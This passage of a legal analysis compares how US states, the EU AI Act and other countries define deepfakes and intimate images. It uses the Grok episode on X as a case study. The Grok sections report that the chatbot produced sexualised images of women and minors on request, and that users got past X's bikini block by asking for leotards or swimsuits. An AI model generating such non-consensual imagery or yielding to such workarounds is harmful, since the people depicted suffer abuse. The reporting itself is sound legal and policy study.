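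### Minnesota and the same Harris video

Minnesota makes it a crime to disseminate a deep fake without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*). The accused must know that it is a deep fake or recklessly disregard whether it is. The ban applies in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and again once absentee voting has started.

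An ordinary first offence carries up to 90 days in jail, and a repeat within five years carries up to five years. A candidate for state or local office who is found guilty also forfeits the nomination or the office. Prosecutors, the person depicted and an injured candidate can all ask a court to block the material. The law contains no exception for satire.

Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. They asked for an injunction suspending the law until the case ended. Judge Laura Provinzino refused in January 2025, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, upheld her decision in February 2026. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional.

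The courts did have to decide whether the Harris video was a deep fake, because people can challenge a criminal law in advance only if they face a credible threat of prosecution. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Colloton of the Eighth Circuit wrote that Kohls's videos, "labeled as parodies, are not deep fakes under the statute" (Colloton, 2026). He relied on the principle from defamation law that a parody label signals to viewers that the statements are not meant as fact. Kohls therefore faced no credible threat of prosecution and could not sue.

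Franson had shared the video with no label, and the court agreed that the law arguably covered what she did. The state's lawyers had argued that no reasonable person would believe the video even without a label. But their own expert had testified that users often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real, and there was evidence that a sitting governor and a sitting US senator had thought this video was realistic. Franson still lost, because she had waited sixteen months to seek an injunction against a law she herself had voted for.

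The same video was thus outside the definition when Kohls posted it and arguably inside it when Franson did. The word "parody" appeared in the title of Kohls's post but not in the video. In a petition for rehearing, Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) argued that the statutory test depends only on how realistic a video is and contains no exception for an accompanying label. This argument has some force, since the statute has no clause on labels. But the test depends on what a reasonable person would believe, and a reasonable person normally reads the title.

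The Eighth Circuit denied the rehearing. Its interpretation protects satirists who label their work and leaves others open to prosecution, so a cautious satirist in Minnesota has to add a label. Mendez refused to let California impose a similar rule. The burden in Minnesota is lighter, because a word in the title was enough for Kohls, and a prosecutor would also have to prove intent to injure a candidate or influence an election result. But many political satirists would admit to that intent.

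Whether open debate can correct deepfakes, which mattered in the California case, was also at issue in Minnesota. Attorney General Keith Ellison submitted two expert declarations arguing that it cannot. One, by Professor Jeff Hancock, cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented when he used it. Judge Provinzino excluded his declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

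The ruling on labels could also matter outside elections, because Minnesota's offence on intimate deepfakes has almost the same realism test. If a label stops a convincing campaign video from being a deep fake, a man who posts a convincing fake nude of a colleague with the caption "AI fake" can make the same argument. A label keeps voters from being misled, but it does little for the colleague. Minnesota's courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of a state statute, and they might well read the intimate-image law differently because of its purpose. Legislators could remove the doubt by copying the Texas clause on labels.

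X sued Minnesota separately in 2025, relying on Section 230 as well as the First Amendment. That December, Provinzino refused to rule in X's favour because the company had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. FindLaw explains that she thought X was unlikely to spread deepfakes recklessly or try to influence an election.

X then amended its complaint. In September 2026 Ellison asked the judge to dismiss that version too, arguing that the company still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. Kohls and Franson's lawsuit is meanwhile on hold in case the court decides to coordinate it with X's.

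### The Pelosi video

The slurred Pelosi video of May 2019 is a useful test of these laws because it was one of the most influential political fakes of its time and was made without AI. It relied on simple changes, such as altering the pitch of the sound, which made it easier to produce and to detect than a true deepfake.

The Pelosi video was made without AI, but that would not exclude it in Minnesota, where a deep fake has to depend substantially on "technical means" and not on a human impersonator. It was a video, and many people found it believable. However, it must also show speech or conduct in which the person "did not in fact engage", and Pelosi had spoken the words, though not in that slurred way. A prosecutor would have to argue that the manner of speaking is part of the speech, or that appearing drunk is conduct. The argument is plausible but might not succeed. AB 2839 would have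 raised the same question, because it required that the candidate did not do or say the thing shown.

The video's date could also have been a problem. It appeared about a year and a half before the next congressional election. Minnesota's ban applies only in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting has begun for a presidential primary or a state or local election. It would have covered someone who spread the video there that month only if one of those periods was under way. Legislators include such time limits to restrict speech as little as possible, but a false impression can last much longer than the period before a vote.

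### Enforcement so far

None of the rulings in California or Minnesota concerns a person punished for an election deepfake. Satirists, a legislator and online platforms brought the cases before facing any penalty. The legal surveys of 2025 and 2026 mention no conviction, fine or award of damages under any state's election deepfake law. This suggests that enforcement is rare, though the surveys could have missed a small case from a local race.

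California had little opportunity to enforce its laws, because Mendez suspended AB 2839 after about two weeks and the state agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against online services. Minnesota has had its law since 2023, and the litigation there has concerned only the courts' refusal to suspend it. Minnesota's attorney general could still prosecute someone who passes off a convincing fake as real during the absentee voting period. So far his office has mostly appeared in court to argue that the law's challengers are not at risk from it.

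## "Deep fake" in the EU AI Act and its counterparts elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act, published in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, uses the popular term, spelled "deep fake", but defines it broadly enough to include some AI-generated sofa advertisements. Article 3(60) covers pictures, sound and video that someone has made or altered with AI, on two conditions. The content must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and it must be liable to give someone the false impression that it is authentic or truthful. The definition does not require sexual or election-related content, lack of consent, harm or any particular motive.

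### A duty to label

The AI Act's definition determines when someone has to add a label, whereas most of the American definitions determine whether someone has committed a crime or can be sued. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required the "deployer" of an AI system to disclose that a deep fake is artificial. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026). National authorities enforce the duty, together with the Commission's AI Office for some systems.

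The main guide to the definition is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, less than two weeks before the labelling duty began. The Commission explains that people must be able to see or hear the label without special tools by the time they first encounter the content. A deployer therefore cannot rely on the hidden, machine-readable mark that the AI system's developer must embed. A voluntary code of practice, summarised in the law firm Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI*, adds that a label on a picture should contain the letters "AI", a video should carry its label from the start, and a sound recording should open with a short audible disclaimer.

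The Act lightens the disclosure duty for satire but does not remove it. If a deep fake is part of an evidently satirical, artistic or fictional work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that does not spoil the work, for example in a film's end credits. This partly answers the American judge's complaint that California's compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke". But a satirist still has to disclose that AI made or altered the material, so calling a video a parody, as Kohls did with the Harris advertisement, would probably not be enough. The Commission also interprets "evidently" strictly, so the ordinary label applies if the audience might not recognise the satire.

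The labelling duty in Article 50(4) does little for victims of sexual fakes. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague in his spare time is probably not a deployer, and neither is a website that only hosts the picture. If he made such pictures as a business, he could comply by labelling them. The label would not make them lawful, because national criminal law on intimate images still applies, as the Commission notes. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

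### Resemblance, existence, subject and false appearance

The Commission divides the definition into four criteria, and content must meet all of them.

A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, adds that a deep fake's resemblance to its subject must be "appreciable". The Commission takes this to mean a high level of similarity, judged partly by whether the content reproduces the subject's distinctive features. The content does not have to be identical to the subject.

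The Commission interprets "existing" in the AI Act's definition of a deep fake to include anything that exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". This excludes dragons, elephants driving cars and people flying without machines. A photorealistic portrait of a woman who has never lived can therefore be a deep fake in the EU, though not a digital forgery in the US.

In the Act's definition of "deep fake", "persons" includes realistic avatars and imitations of a real person's voice or behaviour, "objects" includes consumer goods, and "entities" means animals and other living things. The definition does not cover text, but the Act separately requires labels on AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. That duty does not apply if someone has checked the substance of the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. If a language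 model had written the articles by Oliver Taylor, the invented student, and newspaper editors had checked them properly, the articles would need no label, but an AI-generated portrait of him beside the byline could be a deep fake.

To be a deep fake under the EU AI Act, content must be capable of misleading someone about its authenticity or truthfulness. The Commission considers content authentic if it is what it purports to be, such as a recording of a real event, and truthful if the facts it conveys are correct. The deployer does not need to have intended to deceive anyone.

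The Commission also rejects judging this last criterion by an average viewer. If a deployer can foresee that children, or older people with little experience of AI, will see the content, it is enough that it would mislead them. A fake that most adults would spot could therefore fail an American realism test and still be a deep fake in the EU. Deployers do not have to consider every possible repost, so a company that shows a video only to paying subscribers can judge it by how those subscribers would see it.

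Context can also take realistic material out of the definition. Cinema audiences do not expect every background to be real, so ordinary special effects usually fall outside it, but a fully AI-generated actor or a digitally younger version of a real one is probably still a deep fake. Small edits, such as removing a passer-by or correcting the colour, usually do not create a deep fake.

Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, describe a difficult case in which Google's Best Take feature swaps faces in a group photograph so that everybody is smiling with their eyes open. A family using it at home has no labelling duty, but a wedding photographer might. Every guest was there and the faces are their own, but the moment shown never happened. The Commission's exception for "cosmetic adjustments" may cover this edit. But under its account, authenticity also depends on whether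 the picture shows people's actual behaviour, so the photographer cannot be sure.

### Two deep fakes and two that are not

In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses a realistic synthetic avatar of its chief executive to congratulate employees on the year's results. The avatar is a deep fake because it resembles a real person and employees may believe that the executive recorded the message. This holds even if the executive approved every word and the results are accurate, since a truthful message can still be inauthentic. The example involves none of the impersonation, deception or malice that, as Reed Smith notes, the everyday term suggests.

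An AI-generated picture of a product on its packaging is also a deep fake, even with no person in it, if it can mislead buyers, for instance by making the product look better than it does in real life. It qualifies because the product is an existing object and the picture gives a false impression of it.

An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deep fake, even if it is photorealistic. The tower exists, but a sphinx could not, and the scene is unlikely to mislead anyone.

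The closest case is an advertisement that places a real car in an AI-generated landscape. The landscape could plausibly exist, and viewers may well think the photographer went there. The Commission nevertheless leaves the advertisement out as long as it is unlikely to mislead people about the car's appearance, characteristics or use. This assumes that the setting doesn't matter to what buyers learn about the car. If the AI showed the car climbing a slope that the real car could not climb, the setting would matter and the advertisement would probably need a label.

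The retail trade body EuroCommerce had asked for a wider exception in June 2026, according to Reuters' *AI-generated ads should be exempt from EU transparency rules, retail association says* (2026). It wanted the definition to leave out advertisements "not intended to mislead users", such as those with a generated living room around a sofa or enhanced product pictures. Under the final guidelines, the living room probably falls outside the definition, for the same reason as the car's landscape. An enhanced picture is covered if it flatters the sofa enough to mislead buyers, whatever the retailer intended.

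### The dispute over "existing"

The Commission's reading of "existing" is the part of the guidelines most open to challenge. Eitrem, a lawyer in Oslo, argues in *Deep fakes in the AI Act* that the definition probably requires a specific existing person or thing. He reasons that legislators could have written "natural" persons and objects if they had wanted to cover realistic content generally. In *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, a note on the draft guidelines, the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that under the Commission's approach a natural-looking but fictitious person counts even though no identifiable person's rights are involved.

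Advertising bodies made a similar objection before the Commission had drafted its final text. EASA (2025), which represents Europe's advertising self-regulators, argued that the words "resembles" and "existing" exclude generic scenes and people. It also argued that the choice of "deep fake" shows legislators had in mind a recognisable person who appears to do or say something they did not. This second argument is weak because the Act defines the term more broadly than people use it. Its definition lists objects and places as well as persons, though hardly anyone calls a misleading picture of a building a deepfake.

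The argument from the word "existing" is stronger. If anything plausible counts as existing, the word adds little to the separate requirement that the content appear authentic, and courts are normally reluctant to treat a word in a statute as superfluous.

Łabuz (2025), in *A Teleological Interpretation of the Definition of DeepFakes*, proposes interpreting the AI Act's definition of "deep fake" according to the Act's purpose, so that it includes fakes with no identifiable subject. He warns that a narrow reading would let some synthetic media escape the labelling duty. The European Commission also argues from purpose, on the ground that Article 50(4) is meant to reduce deception and manipulation as well as impersonation. A fabricated photograph of injured civilians in an unnamed town can mislead voters even if none of the people in it exist.

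Eitrem acknowledges that the narrow reading also has a practical difficulty. With so many people in the world, an artificially generated face may happen to resemble a real person, and deployers would find it hard to apply a duty that depended on such a coincidence.

The guidelines are expressly non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question. The literal reading fits the word better, but the Court also routinely considers purpose, which favours the Commission's reading. A company fined over an invented model would therefore have a serious defence but could not be sure of winning.

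Until there is a ruling, cautious companies will probably label more than the literal text requires. Broadcasters warned in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) that the draft would lead to systematic over-labelling of trusted media. EASA expected people to ignore labels that appear everywhere, and feared that audiences would assume unlabelled material was true, which dishonest publishers could exploit.

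### Fakes made without AI

The slurred Pelosi video falls outside Article 3(60) because it was made without AI, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act, can cover it. That act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. One measure they may take, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to put "prominent markings" on an image, recording or video that appreciably resembles existing people, things or events and falsely appears authentic.

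Much of that wording matches the AI Act, but the Digital Services Act does not call the material a deep fake and applies however it was made. It also makes the platform that spreads the material responsible, not its maker. Marking is only one possible measure, so a platform could reduce the risk another way.

A commentary on a University of Sydney site welcomed the AI Act's definition but criticised the EU for describing deepfakes slightly differently in three legal acts, with two versions in the AI Act alone. The differences could cause disputes over interpretation.

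### Six laws outside the AI Act

National legislators have increasingly turned from general bans on false information to particular harms such as deepfakes. Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, collected 409 laws, policies and proposals on harmful online information, including 11 new ones from 2016 and 71 from 2025. They sorted them by purpose rather than wording, which is sensible because laws on much the same material have very different names.

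**China** regulates "deep synthesis". The everyday Chinese word for a deepfake means "deep forgery", which would be a poor description of most of what the rules cover. In force since January 2023, they apply to the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to produce text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, including chatbot answers and computer-generated music as well as face swaps. The material need not show a real person or look authentic. Whether it could mislead the public matters later, when a service has to decide whether to add a conspicuous label. Services that offer face or voice editing must also prompt users to get the consent of the person whose face or voice they are editing.

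**India** added "synthetically generated information" to its rules for online services in February 2026. The term covers sound, pictures and video made or altered with a computer so that they seem real, and that show a person or event in a way people are likely to take for a real one. The definition isn't limited to AI, so an edit made in ordinary software can qualify, and so can a depiction of an invented person. It leaves out text, despite the word "information", and excludes routine editing done in good faith. It refers to people and events but not objects, so a flattering photograph of a product seems to fall outside it.

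**South Korea**'s special act on sexual crimes has an offence headed "false video material", which the press and politicians usually call "deepfake". The offence covers editing, synthesising or processing pictures, video or sound of someone's face, body or voice, against that person's will, in a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. It does not mention AI. A sexual recording in a cloned voice can qualify, unlike in Texas. Despite the word "false", the text does not require the material to be realistic, so it could cover the crude, labelled picture of a colleague that falls outside the Texas and Minnesota offences.

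South Korea widened its offence of making sexual deepfakes in October 2024. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the maker intended to distribute the material, and people who knowingly possess or watch it can also be punished. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a singer for his own use therefore commits an offence, even if he admires her.

In 2025 Denmark's government proposed using copyright law to give everyone a right against "realistic, digitally generated imitations" of their personal characteristics, such as their appearance and voice. A person could demand the removal of an imitation published without consent, and the right would last for 50 years after death. It would cover even imitations that are not sexual, harmful or deceptive, such as flattering ones, but with an exception for parody and satire. The government planned for the change to take effect in March 2026, though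 legislators can alter a bill's wording and timetable before it becomes law.

**Italy** made harmful AI fakes a crime in October 2025. The offence does not use the word "deepfake", and its heading refers to content "generated or altered" with AI systems. It punishes anyone who causes a person unjust harm by spreading, without that person's consent, images, videos or voices falsified with AI and liable to mislead people about whether they are genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. The material need not be sexual, so a cloned voice that ruins someone's reputation can qualify. The offence otherwise stays close to the popular idea of a deepfake, since it requires AI, a real victim and a convincing fake.

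Australia put "deepfake" in the title of a law, as US legislators often do. The Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 made it an offence to use a phone or internet service to send sexual material that depicts, or appears to depict, another adult without that person's consent. The offence is broader than the title suggests because it covers unaltered material as well as material created or changed with technology, so it includes genuine pictures such as those people used to call revenge porn. It is also narrower, because the federal offence covers sending the material but not merely making it.

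Two cases show how much the definitions differ. In the first, a company advertises with a realistic AI-generated saleswoman who resembles nobody in particular. In the second, a man uses editing software without AI to make a convincing fake nude of a colleague and posts it online without her consent.

| Law | The invented saleswoman | The colleague |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered on the Commission's reading, not on the literal one | Not covered, because he did not use AI |
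| China, deep synthesis | Covered | Probably not covered, because he edited the picture by hand |
| India | Covered | Probably covered |
| South Korea | Not covered | Covered |
| Denmark, 2025 proposal | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Italy | Not covered | Not covered, because he did not use AI |
| Australia | Not covered | Covered |

Only the three laws that require labels cover the saleswoman. A label protects the audience, so it can be useful even when the picture shows no real person. The other four laws protect the person depicted, so they cannot apply unless that person is real. The colleague's position depends more on whether legislators limited the definition to content made with a particular tool. In Italy she would have to rely on a different law.

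## What counts as an intimate image

In the examples so far, the man's fake image shows his colleague naked. If it showed her in a bikini instead, several of those laws would not apply, because they cover only intimate images, and each legislature has its own list of what counts as intimate. The body parts, states of undress or acts that a picture must show are called the content element. What this element should cover became an urgent question at the end of 2025, when users of X began publicly asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in pictures, often down to a bikini.

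### The federal list

The TAKE IT DOWN Act takes its definition of "intimate visual depiction" from the 2022 U.S. law that lets victims sue over intimate images. According to the law firm Willkie's summary, *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025), the term covers an adult's genitals, pubic area or anus, female nipples, and identifiable people engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The 2022 law requires the body parts to be uncovered, and it also includes pictures of sexual fluids on a person's body or coming from it.

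A digital forgery must be both an intimate visual depiction and a realistic fake of an identifiable person. An altered photograph can qualify if a reasonable person would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

A digital forgery must be an intimate visual depiction, so a fake image of a woman in her underwear does not qualify, however realistic, unless it shows sexually explicit conduct.

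Grok posted its pictures below the requests for them, so anyone reading the thread could see that they were fake. That should make little difference, because the federal realism test, like the Texas one, does not depend on whether anyone believed the picture was real. But the federal law has no clause on labels like Texas's, so a defendant could argue that a large "AI" mark across the image makes it distinguishable from a real one when "viewed as a whole".

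### The English list

The list for England and Wales, in the *Sexual Offences Act 2003, Section 66D*, is longer. A picture shows someone in an "intimate state" if it shows, or appears to show:

- the person taking part in a sexual act, or doing something else that a reasonable person would consider sexual;
- all or part of the person's exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts;
- the person using the toilet, or related personal care.

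"Exposed" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. It includes body parts visible through wet or transparent clothing and parts covered only by underwear. It also includes parts hidden by something other than clothing, such as a hand or a digital blur, if the hidden area is no bigger than underwear would typically cover. A fake nude of a colleague with black bars of that size is therefore still an intimate image.

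Subsection (8) makes an exception for anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", apart from breastfeeding. Without this exception, a photo of someone in a bikini would often meet the definition, because a bikini leaves part of the breasts and buttocks bare.

The *Sexual Offences Act 2003, Section 66A* defines "photograph" to include a computer-made image that appears to be one, so an obvious cartoon does not qualify. The English test is probably easier to meet than the federal one, because a badly edited picture can look like a photograph even if nobody would think it was authentic.

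### Sharing, creating and asking

The federal offence covers only publishing the picture through an online service or threatening to do so. A man who makes a fake nude and shows it to friends on his phone does not commit it, though he would commit an offence in England, where sharing under the *Sexual Offences Act 2003, Section 66B* includes showing a picture to one other person.

English law also covers people who never share an image. Since 6 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 138*, it has been an offence to create a "purported intimate image" of an adult, or to ask for one, without that adult's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The request is an offence even if nobody makes the image or the person asked is abroad. Asking for a particular detail to be included in such an image is also an offence. Defendants have a defence if they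 prove a reasonable excuse.

Under Parliament's definition, a person who alters a real photograph has not "created" a purported intimate image if the result shows no new person and nothing intimate that the original did not show. This protects someone who changes the background of a nude. It might also protect someone who edits a photograph of a woman in her underwear to make the underwear skimpier, though sharing the result without her consent would still be an offence.

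The request offence largely avoids the question, which lawyers raised about Grok, of whether the user or the company that runs the chatbot creates the picture. Mills & Reeve's *What does the law have to say about Grok* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that a user who writes the prompt has at least requested the image. That seems right for a prompt posted publicly on X. It is less certain for a prompt typed privately into an app, because the statute describes a request as one made to a person or available to people. To hold the user liable in that case, a court would have to treat the company as the recipient or find that the user created the image.

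Minnesota's HF 1606 concerns a third act, providing the tool. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, explain that it forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person. A federal appeals court has temporarily blocked this ban in xAI's lawsuit.

The ban's scope depends on the phrase "intimate parts", which Minnesota statutes define in two ways. In the state's deep fake offence, it means the genitals, pubic area, anus and a woman's nipple, which is close to the federal list. In its sexual assault law, it includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. A tool that only puts women in bikinis would fall outside the ban under the narrower definition but could fall inside it under the wider one, since almost any bikini leaves the inner thigh bare.

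### What users asked Grok for

Grok, made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has its own account on X. Users could reply to a woman's post, tag the account and write something like "put her in a bikini". They also asked for underwear, transparent clothing and sexualised poses, according to the University of Oxford (2026). Grok posted the result on X, potentially to a huge audience. Victims had raised concerns earlier, but the practice attracted wide attention only after Grok sexualised pictures of minors and generated an image of the Princess of Wales in a bikini.

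The most detailed early evidence comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics. Bouchaud collected two samples covering 25 December to 1 January, without filtering for content. The first contained 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and a language model classed at least a quarter of them as requests for images. About 95% of the posts were replies, and in 97.5% of those cases someone else had written the original post.

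The second sample was 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to record whether each one showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether the person was in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. The results were:

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Showed a person | 94% | All 20,000 images |
| Showed someone in minimal attire | 53% | All 20,000 images |
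| Showed someone in minimal attire | 55% | Images that showed a person |
| Appeared to be women | 81% | People in minimal attire |
| Showed a recognised public figure | 6% | All 20,000 images |

A manual check of 100 images produced similar proportions. The low share of public figures suggests that most targets were ordinary users or minor influencers. A later policy brief, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes all 50,000 posts in the first sample as image requests, which overstates the original finding up to fourfold.

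These figures can't show how many images were illegal. "Minimal attire" combines underwear, which English law treats as intimate, with bikinis, which it usually does not. The model did not record consent, and some people may have asked for pictures of themselves. The largest estimate, from the campaign group the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over 11 days, an average of 190 a minute. AFP reported that the group also did not say how many were made without the consent of the person shown.

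### What X changed

X first warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers, which Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, called "monetizing abuse", according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*.

On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing "such as bikinis". According to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, X also said it would block the creation of images of real people in "bikinis, underwear and similar attire" in places where that is illegal. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing minimal attire had fallen from about half to under 10% by 13–14 January, so at least some of the safeguards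 were probably working before the announcement.

Under the new rule, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis, but users could still get it to put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, The New York Times (2026) reported. The newspaper had earlier used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. The restriction did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found far more explicit material, including full nudity.

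X named bikinis in its rule but limited part of the rule to places where such pictures are illegal. Fake bikini pictures are legal in many of the places where politicians were demanding action.

### A bikini under three laws

Suppose a man uses AI to alter a photograph of a woman in a winter coat so that it shows her standing on a beach in a bikini, and posts the result on X without her consent. The picture looks real, and her friends recognise her.

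The federal offence does not apply, because standing on a beach is not sexually explicit conduct and the bikini covers every body part on the list. It would not apply even if she could prove serious psychological harm and he had meant to cause it.

In England the picture passes the first stage, because it shows part of her breasts and probably her buttocks. It then falls within the exception, because women ordinarily wear bikinis in public. The test is whether that kind of thing is ordinarily seen in public, and the wording does not make it depend on what this woman would wear. The exception therefore applies equally to a woman who always covers her hair and arms outside her home and to one who goes to the beach every week.

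McGlynn (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok must stop facilitating abuse*, wrote that under English law Grok's images of people in underwear could be unlawful, but those of people in bikinis generally were not unless the prompts produced a clearly sexual scenario. Underwear and a bikini can cover the same area of skin, so the distinction follows social convention and has little to do with how much of the body is visible.

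| What the altered photograph shows | Federal offence of publishing it | English offences | Minnesota's ban on the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bikini on a beach | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only on the wide meaning of "intimate parts" |
| Underwear | Not covered | Covered | The same |
| A bikini in a clearly sexual scene | Covered only if the conduct is sexually explicit | Probably covered | The same |
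| A naked body | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Some of Grok's pictures, such as those The New York Times described of women drenched in fluids, did not fit neatly into any of these rows. The federal list can cover a picture that shows a sexual fluid on a woman's body, even if she is fully dressed. The English list covers such pictures less clearly, because a woman whose face someone has digitally defaced is not doing anything sexual herself. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026, Schedule 13*, has since created an offence of sharing a "semen-defaced image" without consent, whatever the person is wearing. The offence had not come into force by July 2026, and the schedule leaves the list of intimate states unchanged.

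### Should a bikini count?

AI Forensics argues that laws focused on sexually explicit material miss much of the harm, and cites images of women in bikinis and of a Muslim woman whose hijab AI has removed. Both take away a woman's choice about how others see her, and a definition based on a list of body parts covers that harm poorly.

*Did Grok break the law?*, by the American free-speech group FIRE, warns that many of the proposed new laws would raise serious First Amendment concerns. After British politicians criticised Grok, Musk posted an image of the prime minister, Keir Starmer, in a bikini. The image was probably meant to humiliate Starmer, who presumably did not consent, but it was also mockery of a politician during a political dispute. An offence covering all non-consensual bikini pictures would include it unless legislators added a defence for satire.

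The English clause on what a reasonable person would consider sexual is a sensible compromise, because it covers the worst of the bikini pictures and leaves out the Starmer joke. It doesn't cover the plain picture on the beach, even if the man posts it to degrade the woman. Legislators could cover that picture by adding intent to humiliate as an alternative to nudity, but prosecutors would again have to prove motive, a requirement that weakened the 2015 offence.

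### Three investigations

France had opened an inquiry by 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January. In three of the longer investigations, the regulators are applying different laws, which shows how much the content element matters.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Ofcom (2026) is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, took appropriate steps to keep people in the UK from seeing it, and removed it quickly. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has to use the definition in section 66D to enforce these duties, so it matters whether a picture showed underwear or a bikini. In February Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal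 images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not cover some chatbots.

Ofcom published an update on the investigation of X in October 2026, nine months after the investigation began. A month earlier, it had warned technology companies in general that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in enough safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A photograph of a recognisable woman is personal data whatever she is wearing, so the bikini exception should not matter.

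The European Commission opened its investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. The act requires X to assess and reduce the risks of gender-based violence and harm to fundamental rights, as well as illegal content, so large numbers of lawful bikini pictures could also count against it. But AI Forensics notes that the act did not cover Grok's separate website and app.

The Commission had ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 3 December, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) still described the investigation as a critical test of how the act works in practice and asked whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

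### Recognising the person

An intimate image of an adult also has to show a real person. Under the federal offence, a birthmark can be enough to identify that person even if the face is not shown, and a distinctive tattoo should be too. A name in the caption is a harder case because it is not obviously the same kind of distinguishing feature, though it is enough for Minnesota's deep fake offence.

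The English offences have no separate definition of an identifiable person. Prosecutors have to prove that the picture shows, or appears to show, a particular individual. If the person's face is hidden, they can look at how the picture was made. The original file of an edited photograph can be enough to identify the person. On X, the original was often in the woman's own post, directly above Grok's version.

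Wholly synthetic images are harder to classify. Mai and colleagues explain that a face swap, or an edit that replaces only the clothing, can include the real person's likeness because of how it is made. A picture generated from scratch may reproduce a face fully, partly or not at all. They found no guidance on how close the resemblance must be, or on which features count.

Software cannot yet reliably tell whether a synthetic image shows a real person. In one study that Mai and colleagues discuss, researchers compared the output of six systems for making synthetic faces with the real faces used to train them. They found matches in every dataset, but some of the matched pictures contained no visible face, and human reviewers disagreed about others. Forensic experts can identify people by skin marks, veins or knuckle patterns, but it is unclear whether these features remain reliable in synthetic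 images.

If a man generates a nude of an invented woman who happens to resemble a stranger, he probably commits neither the US federal offence nor the English one, because he does not know of the stranger and does not intend to depict her. If he asks for a nude of a named colleague seen from behind, the image may contain nothing that anyone could recognise. That would probably defeat a prosecution in the US, but in England he has already committed the request offence, since prosecutors can prove from the prompt whom he meant.

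### Why images of children follow different rules

Consent is irrelevant under laws on child sexual abuse material, because a child cannot give it. In both the US and England it is a crime to create the material, not only to publish it. In England it is a crime to possess it even if no real child appears in it. US federal law is narrower on synthetic images. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene synthetic images.

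English law also sets a lower content threshold for images of children. A photorealistic image only has to be "indecent", which can include an erotic pose without nudity. A separate offence covers some drawings and cartoons. The woman's bikini picture is lawful partly because people see bikinis in public, but the law on indecent images does not have that exception.

Under some of these laws, what matters is how old the person looks. The English offences of creating and requesting intimate images apply only if the predominant impression the picture gives is that the person is an adult. If a fake nude makes a 20-year-old look like a child, prosecutors have to use the law on child abuse images instead.

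The TAKE IT DOWN Act has a separate offence for intimate images of minors, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. It requires intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually, and it excludes child pornography, which older laws cover. According to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, the offence was meant to cover intimate images of minors that did not meet the existing definition of child pornography.

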